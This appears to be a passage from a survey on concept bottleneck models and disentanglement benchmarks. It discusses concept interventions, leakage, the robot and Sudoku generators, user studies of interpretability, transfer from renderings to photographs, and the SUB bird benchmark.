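Before any correction, all the models performed about equally, with concept accuracy of 61% to 62% and label accuracy of 58% to 60%. When the researchers corrected the most uncertain concepts first, accuracy rose faster for the stochastic models than for the standard ones. The stochastic model that used one covariance matrix for all inputs did slightly better than the one that predicted a matrix for each input. On photographs, the second did better, presumably because real dependencies differ between images.

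### If the correlation changes

Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not test their model on data with a different correlation, but the update formula shows that a true correction can make another prediction worse. If the bird in the example has a yellow body and a black crown, correctly telling the model that the body is yellow raises the probability of a yellow crown to 83%. For a model trained on the 45/5 mix, correcting the size to "large" shifts the colour towards red, whereas a standard model would leave the colour unchanged. The shift is in the right direction for 90% of large objects in the training mix but only 50% in an uncorrelated test set.

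The damage depends on how clearly the image shows the second concept. The covariance describes the uncertainty that remains after the network has processed the image. A version that predicts the covariance for each image can therefore give a clearly visible colour a small variance, so the predicted colour hardly changes when someone corrects the other concept. A single covariance for all images cannot adapt like this, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend it only where fixed dependencies are a reasonable assumption. They also note that users could edit the covariance by hand, which might help someone who knows how the correlation has changed, but they leave this to future work.

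### Robots with known parts

Skirzyński and colleagues built two generators to find out when corrections help. The first is the robot generator described earlier, which draws fictional robots called Glorps and Drents for a model to tell apart. Researchers can set the class rule, the frequency of each robot, which parts count as concepts, and how many concept labels are wrong or missing. They can also produce the robots as images, text or tables, and lower the image resolution until some parts are hard to see.

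In the main experiment, five parts and the foot shape count towards "Glorp", and knees and elbows count against it. Someone who knows all the parts can classify 99% of robots correctly, but elbows are not among the concepts, which limits accuracy to about 93% under the published rule. The detectors also cannot recognise knees, which lowers the limit to about 91%, so a person who can see the knees could improve accuracy by correcting that concept.

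The researchers compared a standard concept bottleneck model with a concept embedding model, ProbCBM and an energy-based model. For each robot, they estimated the probability that a correction would change the label, and corrected the robot's concepts only if it exceeded 20%. The table gives label accuracy before and after they set every concept of the selected robots to its true value. The black-box baseline, an ordinary network without concepts, reached 88%.

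| Model | True concepts | One concept missing | Machine-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% | 71.9% → 53.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 82.1% → 73.8% |
| Energy-based model | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% | 83.8% → 72.9% |

With the true concepts, corrections lifted all four models above the black box, and the standard model came within a percentage point of the 93% limit. Just one correction per robot brought the standard model to 91.8%.

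### When a concept is missing

The second set of concepts imitates what annotators might list after seeing only some of the robots. The rule depends on whether the feet are pointy or flat, but this set has a separate concept for each of the six foot types in the training images. For the 40% of test robots with foot types absent from training, correcting the concepts therefore can't indicate whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the standard model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others.

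No architecture beat the black box in this setting, although three of them can pass extra information from the image to the label predictor. The concept embedding model did best, matching the black box at 88.1% with up to three corrections per robot. ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", which it trains to match its concept detector. For knees, which the detector cannot recognise, the two vectors are nearly identical, so the correction discards image information and supplies almost nothing. Removing the concept terms from the energy-based model's training raised its accuracy before correction by about 8 points, which suggests that learning the incomplete concepts had made its image encoding less useful.

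### Machine-made labels and the model's own answers

In the last column of the table, CLIP labelled the same incomplete set of concepts. Entering the true concept values lowered the standard model's accuracy by 18 points. For machine-made labels, the standard model is a version that passes CLIP-based scores to the label predictor. CLIP's labels might have taught the model a different meaning for each concept, or the label predictor might have depended on the exact scores, which any replacement removes.

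The rounding test described earlier can separate them. Skirzyński and colleagues entered the model's own yes/no answers, so any loss must come from the replacement itself. The next table shows the change in the standard model's accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for intervention, averaged over different numbers of corrections.

| Concepts | Own rounded answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
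| True concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| One concept missing | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Machine-made labels | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

With machine-made labels, the replacement alone accounts for most of the loss. The zeros in the first two rows are expected because that version's label predictor already works with yes/no values. Even with the true concepts, the concept embedding model lost 16.4 points when given its own answers, but it gained 18.0 when given the true values, so a loss in this control does not by itself mean that corrections will do harm.

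The same problem appeared on photographs. On 25 species from CUB, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% for a model with human labels and lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% for one with CLIP-based labels. This result comes from a single training run.

### Who makes the corrections

People also make mistakes, so the researchers simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. They compared this expert with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model that answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly overall. The standard model achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections when the expert corrected it, but only 11% when the language model did.

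The difference came from knees, where the language model was right half the time. With the true concepts and one correction per robot, accuracy was 88.6% for the expert and 83.9% for the language model. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, accuracy was 84.0% for the expert and 88.5% for the language model. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, because most corrections concern the concepts that the detector gets wrong.

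A reasonable-looking constraint can also remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a version whose label predictor could not treat knees as evidence against "Glorp", so it ignored them. Its training accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.0% without the constraint. It was more accurate before corrections because it no longer relied on a useless knee detector, but correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint.

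### Checking Sudoku boards

The second generator produces filled-in Sudoku boards, each labeled as valid or invalid. Each board has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and is valid only if all of them are true. Researchers can vary the board size, the resolution, the handwriting, the number of small pencil marks and the share of wrong labels. They can also remove entries or add invalid symbols.

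The aim is to save work. A model labels a board only when it is confident enough to meet a 99% accuracy target, and it defers the others to a person, who can check individual concepts. Saved work is the share of boards the model labels minus the average share of concepts the person checks. For example, if the person checks three of the 27 concepts on a fifth of the boards, this subtracts 2.2 percentage points from saved work.

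| Model, at 50 pixels per cell | No checks | Up to three checks | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.6% | – | – |
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| Concept embedding model | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Energy-based model | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% |

Concept models saved far more work than the black box, which was rarely confident enough to label a board. Checking more concepts did not always help, although the standard model's fall to 74.5% is within the margin of error. Part of the problem was the standard model's label predictor, which gave boards that broke two rules an average probability of 0.89 of being valid, even when it had the correct value of every concept. As a result, about 42% of the model's deferred boards stayed deferred however many concepts the person checked.

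Small detection errors add up over 27 concepts. Lowering the resolution to 10 pixels per cell reduced concept accuracy from 97.5% to 92.3% and raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. If the errors were independent, these shares would be about 50% and 89%. The errors cluster because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.

Neither benchmark measures the effect of correlation strength. The experiments mainly vary which concepts a model has and how good their labels are. Researchers could correlate two robot parts by changing how often each robot appears, but none of the experiments does this in steps. The software's PyPI page, *Concept Benchmark*, lists no parameter for correlation.

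### When leakage does no harm

A model limited to an incomplete set of concepts cannot reliably classify the robots with unfamiliar feet, which illustrates why some researchers defend leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Under *sufficiency*, the part of the representation that interventions do not change, $R$, contains the information that the image $X$ provides about the label $Y$ beyond the concepts $C$, or $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. Under *localisation*, the information about each concept is in the part that an intervention replaces.

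To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the label error after replacing all the concepts with their true values. A test on CUB used only 22 of the 112 attributes and gave the model 500 extra unlabelled outputs, which could allow a lot of leakage. The model reached 73.3% species accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra outputs, and predicted the concepts almost as well. It also improved when the researcher corrected its concepts, whereas a similar model without the extra term hardly did.

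The two models' label predictors also used the concepts similarly. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same, close to the 4.5 for two independently trained models with different random seeds. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0. This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but it also limits intervention as a test, because a model can respond well to corrections while getting much of its accuracy from information that no concept describes. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can make interventions much less effective when the test data differ from the training data.

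### When correcting some concepts hurts

A person rarely corrects every concept, and the extra training term measures only that case. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average label error after the correction and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ the error before it. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

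Their proof uses a model like the following one. The label is a number, to which "large" contributes 1 and "red" contributes 3. Size is a concept but colour is not, so the model has an extra output for recovering the colour. That output is 1 for "small red" and "large blue" and 0 for the other two combinations, using the predicted size and the true colour. Suppose the model takes a large red object for a small one:

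1. The predicted size is "small" and the extra output is 1, so the label predictor correctly infers "red" and outputs 3. The true label is 4.
2. A person changes the size to "large", while the extra output stays at 1.
3. The label predictor now infers "blue" and outputs 1.

The correction fixed the size but changed the inferred colour, and the error grew from 1 to 3. An extra output that stored the colour directly would have avoided this. The theorem does not quite contradict Espinosa Zarlenga, one of its authors, who had already noted that the two conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections because the label predictor also affects the outcome.

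In synthetic experiments, Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 models with five labelled concepts and between two and fifteen unlabelled ones. They tested every subset of corrections in every order. Without special training, 84% of the orders raised the error above its uncorrected level at some point. The harm from correcting all five labelled concepts increased with the importance of the unlabelled ones, but the largest harm from correcting only some of the five did not.

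After training on fully corrected concepts, correcting every concept helped on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. A second term therefore penalises any increase in label error when one more concept is corrected. To compute this term, each training step samples a few sets of corrected concepts and adds one correction to each. Together, the two terms cut the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%, with almost no change in label accuracy.

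The CUB experiment used 80 sets of 50 attributes and 512 random orders of correction. With only the first term, 91.2% of the orders included a harmful step, and with both terms 51.4% did. These percentages overstate the problem because any increase in average loss above 0.00000001 counted as harmful. With the first term alone, the largest increase averaged 0.0054, which lowers the typical probability of the correct species by about half a per cent. Loss was averaged over the test set, so it could have risen much more for individual images.

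The synthetic concepts had one of three covariance structures: independent, correlated only within the labelled and unlabelled groups, or correlated throughout. The two training terms had similar effects in all three. Verghese and colleagues also suggest that correcting one of two correlated concepts can cause label errors even when no concept is missing, because the label predictor receives an unfamiliar combination, as with the large blue object. Their experiments do not test this, since every dataset had missing concepts and the correlations were random. Researchers could test it with the robot generator by labelling every relevant part, correlating two of them at increasing strengths and correcting only one.

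## What results on generated images say about real ones

Researchers use good scores on these benchmarks to support three claims about a model: its representation matches the known factors, it uses the named concepts to make decisions, and people understand its explanations. One of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
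|---|---|---|
| The representation matches the factors | Scores for each pair of factors on an uncorrelated test set | An average score on correlated images |
| The model uses the concepts | Changes in the label when a tester changes one concept, with a check for leakage | High accuracy on labels and concepts |
| People understand the explanation | Success at a task that requires understanding | A disentanglement score, or people's preferences |

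Label accuracy is especially weak evidence that a model uses its concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave models random strings of letters as concepts. The models still correctly classified more than 85% of the photographs in ImageNet100, which has 100 classes. One linear layer in these models turns image features $f(x)$ into concept scores, and a second turns the scores into labels. Together, the two layers compute $W_f W_c f(x)$, which is equivalent to a single linear layer, $W f(x)$. With enough concepts, training can therefore recover an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called.

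### Whether people understand the dimensions

Disentanglement scores do not involve people, so they can support the third claim only if they predict how well people understand a representation. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. In their task, participants move sliders, one for each dimension of the code, until the model's output matches a target image. They may skip to the next image after trying for 30 seconds (45 for handwritten digits).

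The researchers used dSprites, a set of curves called Sinelines, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each curve in Sinelines is a straight line plus a wave, with five known factors such as slope and frequency. Ninety people recruited online did the tests on dSprites and Sinelines, 30 of them in the slider task, and another 105 worked with the digits. The researchers also interviewed three people about the first two datasets and ten about the digits.

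| Dataset and model | DCI disentanglement | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, ordinary autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, ordinary autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

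The DCI score ranks the models in the same order as people's success with them, but the differences between these models are large. Even with a perfectly disentangled code, people missed a quarter of the dSprites targets. The two variational autoencoders have the same score, yet people found the one for dSprites much harder. Two of its dimensions moved the object diagonally, which confused one interviewee. Correlated factors tend to produce similar codes, in which dimensions encode the sum and difference of two factors. Ross and colleagues did not train any models on correlated factors, so how much such a code hinders people remains untested.

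The choice of task can reverse the result. Other participants saw example images and judged whether one dimension of a new image was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors. Interviewees said they just matched pictures by eye. Periodic factors also lowered accuracy for the true factors, because the lowest and highest values of a rotation look almost the same.

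On the digits, people matched 73% of targets with a model that had received digit labels and 38% with an ordinary autoencoder. This gap narrowly misses the strict significance threshold that Ross and colleagues set to account for 435 tests, but the difference in accumulated error meets it. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. With ten dimensions, this and other losses removed 58% of participants for the autoencoder and 12% for the labelled model, so the true gap is probably larger.

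Later user studies mostly test concepts found in classifiers. In *InfoDisent* (2024), participants saw explanations for a classifier's two leading classes and had to identify which one it had chosen. They did better than random guessing on ImageNet and CUB, but that is a weak standard. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which people study explained examples and then predict the model's output on new images without explanations. But if the model is usually right, a participant can do well by recognising the object. Images that break a correlation would prevent this. For example, if a model's "large" score depends on colour, only a participant who had understood this would predict that the model will call a small red object large.

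Other studies test whether people recognise a concept. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants chose which of four image regions matched a concept. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 users picked out images that did not belong and named the concept. Correlation is a problem for both designs because, if every example shows a large red object, participants may all choose the right region and name the concept "red" even if the network responds to size.

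### What generated images leave out

Generated images lack many of the difficulties of photographs, so a model that succeeds on them may still fail on photographs. When a model fails on generated images, it has usually failed under easier conditions than photographs would present, though generated images can also create difficulties of their own.

| Missing from generated images | Threat to a success result | Threat to a failure result |
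|---|---|---|
| Factors that nobody listed | High: the model may mix them with the listed ones | Moderate: the model may have separated the images in another sensible way |
| Wrong and missing labels | High | Low: correct labels make learning easier |
| Complex textures | High | Low for networks trained on the images, high for pretrained ones |
| Gaps in the grid of combinations | High | Low: the model had every combination available |
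| Many correlations at once | High: weak cues can add up | Moderate: a single perfect correlation may be harsher than real ones |

Gaps in the grid are unavoidable when some combinations are physically impossible. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble et al., 2020) simulates a robot finger and a cube with seven factors. The factor values give 2.9 billion combinations, but the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor, which leaves about 1.5 billion. The dataset contains a million of these, or 0.065%. Some of the autoencoders still separated the factors almost perfectly, but only after training on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Changing one dimension at a time in highly disentangled models sometimes made the finger move through the cube.

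Adding texture to generated images can impair transfer as much as switching to photographs. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, trained autoencoders on one dataset and scored them on another. Models trained on coloured dSprites had a DCI score of 5.4% on the same shapes with background noise, and 10.4% and 7.8% on two sets of photographs. They conclude that disentanglement transfers well between generated datasets with the same factors, but the score with background noise is a clear exception.

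A network pretrained on photographs may do badly on simple renderings only because they look different from its training images. *What's in Common?* (2025) tested multimodal models on everyday objects and found that they generally did worse on generated scenes than on photographs. The researchers suggest that unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control, may be responsible.

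Correlations among many factors are the hardest omission to assess. In most experiments with generated images, researchers correlate only one pair of factors or a few pairs. Concept predictors had trouble on photographs of birds and traffic signs at correlations that did no visible harm in generated scenes. Success with one correlated pair is therefore weak evidence that a model will work on a dataset with hundreds of them.

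### From simulated to photographed objects

MPI3D allows a direct test of transfer because its photographs, simple renderings and realistic renderings cover the same complete grid of factors and differ only in appearance.

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* compares 270 autoencoders, trained using six methods, five settings per method and three random seeds on each of three versions of the dataset. Models trained on renderings had much lower disentanglement scores on photographs than models trained on photographs. This was true even of the realistic renderings, which people can hardly distinguish from the photographs.

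The choice of method and settings transferred better. The researchers took the combination that did best on renderings, trained it on photographs and compared it with a randomly chosen one. It won 72% of the time when chosen on realistic renderings and 78% when chosen on simple ones, where 50% would mean no transfer. Evidently, the renderings did not need to be realistic to help choose a method and settings.

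*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) shows the same pattern with the FactorVAE score. DEAR is the method that the paper introduces.

| Trained on | Scored on | DEAR | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.56 | 0.34 |

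Each method scored nearly the same on renderings and photographs when it was trained and tested on the same kind of image. DEAR lost almost half its score when a model trained on one kind was tested on the other. A benchmark of renderings can therefore help researchers choose a training method, but a trained network's score on it does not show that the network will work on photographs. The MPI3D photographs also show simple objects under controlled lighting, with independent factors, so this evidence covers only a change in appearance.

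Dapueto and colleagues used less controlled photographs of household objects, in which the background and lighting also varied without labels. Their models had been trained on coloured dSprites and not on these objects. A classifier using all the dimensions chose the right category out of 51 for 86% of the images, compared with 37% using only the best single dimension. Information about the category was still present, but it was spread over several dimensions. Further training on the photographs, without labels, hardly changed this.

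Dittadi and colleagues also took 1,809 photographs of their robot, with all seven factors labelled. They found across 1,080 autoencoders that disentanglement predicts how well a model performs outside its training distribution. That finding covers changes as different as a new cube colour and a switch from generated images to photographs, so it does not by itself show that disentanglement helps with photographs.

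### Birds with one attribute changed

Image generators now make it possible to test models trained on photographs with nearly realistic pictures. SUB contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds from CUB species, each with one attribute that the species does not normally have, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A concept bottleneck model that infers attributes from the species should miss the change. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, made the pictures as follows:

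1. They generated 20 pictures of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that a separate classifier always recognised.
2. They used a model that answers questions about images to find 45 attributes it could identify reliably in CUB.
3. For each new combination, they generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise. One was the target bird with the new attribute, and the other was a bird that has the attribute naturally. The generator averaged the two predictions wherever they were similar, strictly at first and less so later, and the researchers discarded the second picture.
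4. They made 500 pictures per combination, removed those in which the question-answering model did not find the new attribute, and kept the 50 it was most confident about.
5. Volunteers checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers removed unreliable attributes and combinations.

This left 32 attributes and 768 combinations of species and attribute. The table gives results for the 17 attributes that CBMs normally use.

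| Model | Detects the new attribute | Does not report the removed attribute | Accuracy on these attributes in CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| CBM, one network per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

Bader and colleagues conclude that none of the models bases its predictions on the visible concepts, since all detect the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. But a model can also score low in the first column by answering "absent" most of the time, as the model with one network per concept did. The sum of the first two columns is a better measure. It is about 100% for a model that ignores the picture and answers "present" at any fixed rate, and near zero for one that recognises the species and lists its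 usual attributes.

The three standard CBMs have totals of 92%, 88% and 100%, which is little evidence that they detect the substitution. The concept embedding model's total of 133% suggests that it responds to the changed attribute, but far less reliably than people, whose total is 191%. With training labels for each photograph instead of each species, the totals for independent and joint training were still only 106% and 94%.

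CLIP and similar networks had to choose one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours, or answer "none". The best was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for random guessing and 92.4% for people. The networks chose the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, so they too seem to rely partly on the kind of bird.

The image generator may have caused some of these errors. The attributes are mostly correct, with volunteers' ratings averaging 98.9% on a scale that counts "somewhat" as half right. But only 27 of the 33 species were recognisable in more than half of the checked pictures, and only ten in more than 90%. When the generator also changes the rest of the bird, the picture no longer isolates one attribute.

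Generated pictures may also differ from photographs in lighting, texture or sharpness, which could confuse a model trained only on CUB. Bader and colleagues did not test the CBMs on generated birds without a substitution, so the size of the failure is uncertain because some of the lost accuracy could come from the change of image source alone. But joint and independent CBMs reported attributes that were no longer there almost half the time, which fits reliance on the species better than a general loss of image quality.

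### When a finding should transfer

The best argument for generated images is that a researcher can change one property of the data, keep the rest fixed, and identify what causes a failure, even if the images do not look real. Skirzyński and colleagues argue that such a finding should transfer to any real task with the same mechanism. For example, since small detection errors added up on the Sudoku boards, they expect the same when a model checks whether a document meets many conditions at once. They do not expect the accuracy figures to transfer, and warn that these may be too optimistic for real data.

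This argument is strongest when the mechanism lies in the labels or the model rather than the pixels. If two concepts have identical labels, those labels cannot be used to tell them apart in any kind of image, and two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one on any dataset. The argument is weaker for findings that depend on the images, such as which of two shapes a network learns first or how strong a correlation must be before accuracy drops.

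*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of both kinds of finding. It compares a CBM trained on the datasets' own concept labels with several that learn concepts from vision-language models, which connect images with text. One of these CBMs, the label-free CBM, learns to match CLIP's concept scores. The table compares it with the ordinary CBM on one generated dataset and two sets of photographs. The label score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

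| Dataset | Label score, ordinary CBM | Label score, label-free CBM | Concept score, ordinary CBM | Concept score, label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| CelebA | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CUB | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

On all three datasets, the label-free CBM predicted labels about as well as the ordinary one, though its concepts were much worse. Debole and colleagues call the concept score an area under the ROC curve, where guessing would give 0.5. The low values suggest that it is instead the area under a precision-recall curve. Guessing on Shapes3D would then give about 0.12, because five of the 42 concepts are true in each image. Whichever metric was used, a good label score did not show that the concepts were good, on renderings or on photographs.

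The precision of vision-language models' concept labels on generated images did not carry over to real ones. Debole and colleagues compared the models' labels with the datasets' original ones. Grounding DINO, which locates described objects in images, had a precision of 97% on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, but 18% on the generated images of Shapes3D. LLaVA, which answers questions about images, fell from 92% to 13%, and CLIP from 53% to 32%. The models have almost certainly encountered ordinary colours and shapes before, so the researchers suspect that the images' artificial look caused the drop. Someone who tested the models only on Shapes3D would have rejected Grounding DINO and LLaVA, even though both were very precise on CUB.

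To apply the argument from shared mechanism, a researcher has to know whether a real task has the mechanism in question, and real concept datasets often make this hard to determine. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and examined the ten datasets they used most. Every one had at least one of four defects:

| Defect | Datasets affected |
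|---|---|
| Subjective concepts | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong or uncertain concept labels | 6 of the 9 they could check |
| Missing concept labels | 5 of 10 |
| No clear practical reason to correct a concept | 5 of 10 |

CUB, which 72 of the papers used, has all four. For the 17 attributes that CUB shares with SUB, Bader and colleagues found that when the species label marked an attribute as present, the annotation of the individual photograph agreed only 57.5% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues found a higher agreement of 82%, probably because they also counted absent attributes, which are easier to agree on.

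Defects like these can distort results in either direction. Species-wide labels, for example, raise the score of a model that only recognises the species and lower the score of one that correctly identifies what the photograph shows. A disagreement between a generated benchmark and CUB is therefore not necessarily evidence against the generated benchmark. Researchers can learn more from the comparison by using the generated images to predict a specific error, then checking for it in a small set of carefully relabelled photographs. If the predicted error is that a network has merged two concepts, split accuracy on these photographs would test the prediction.
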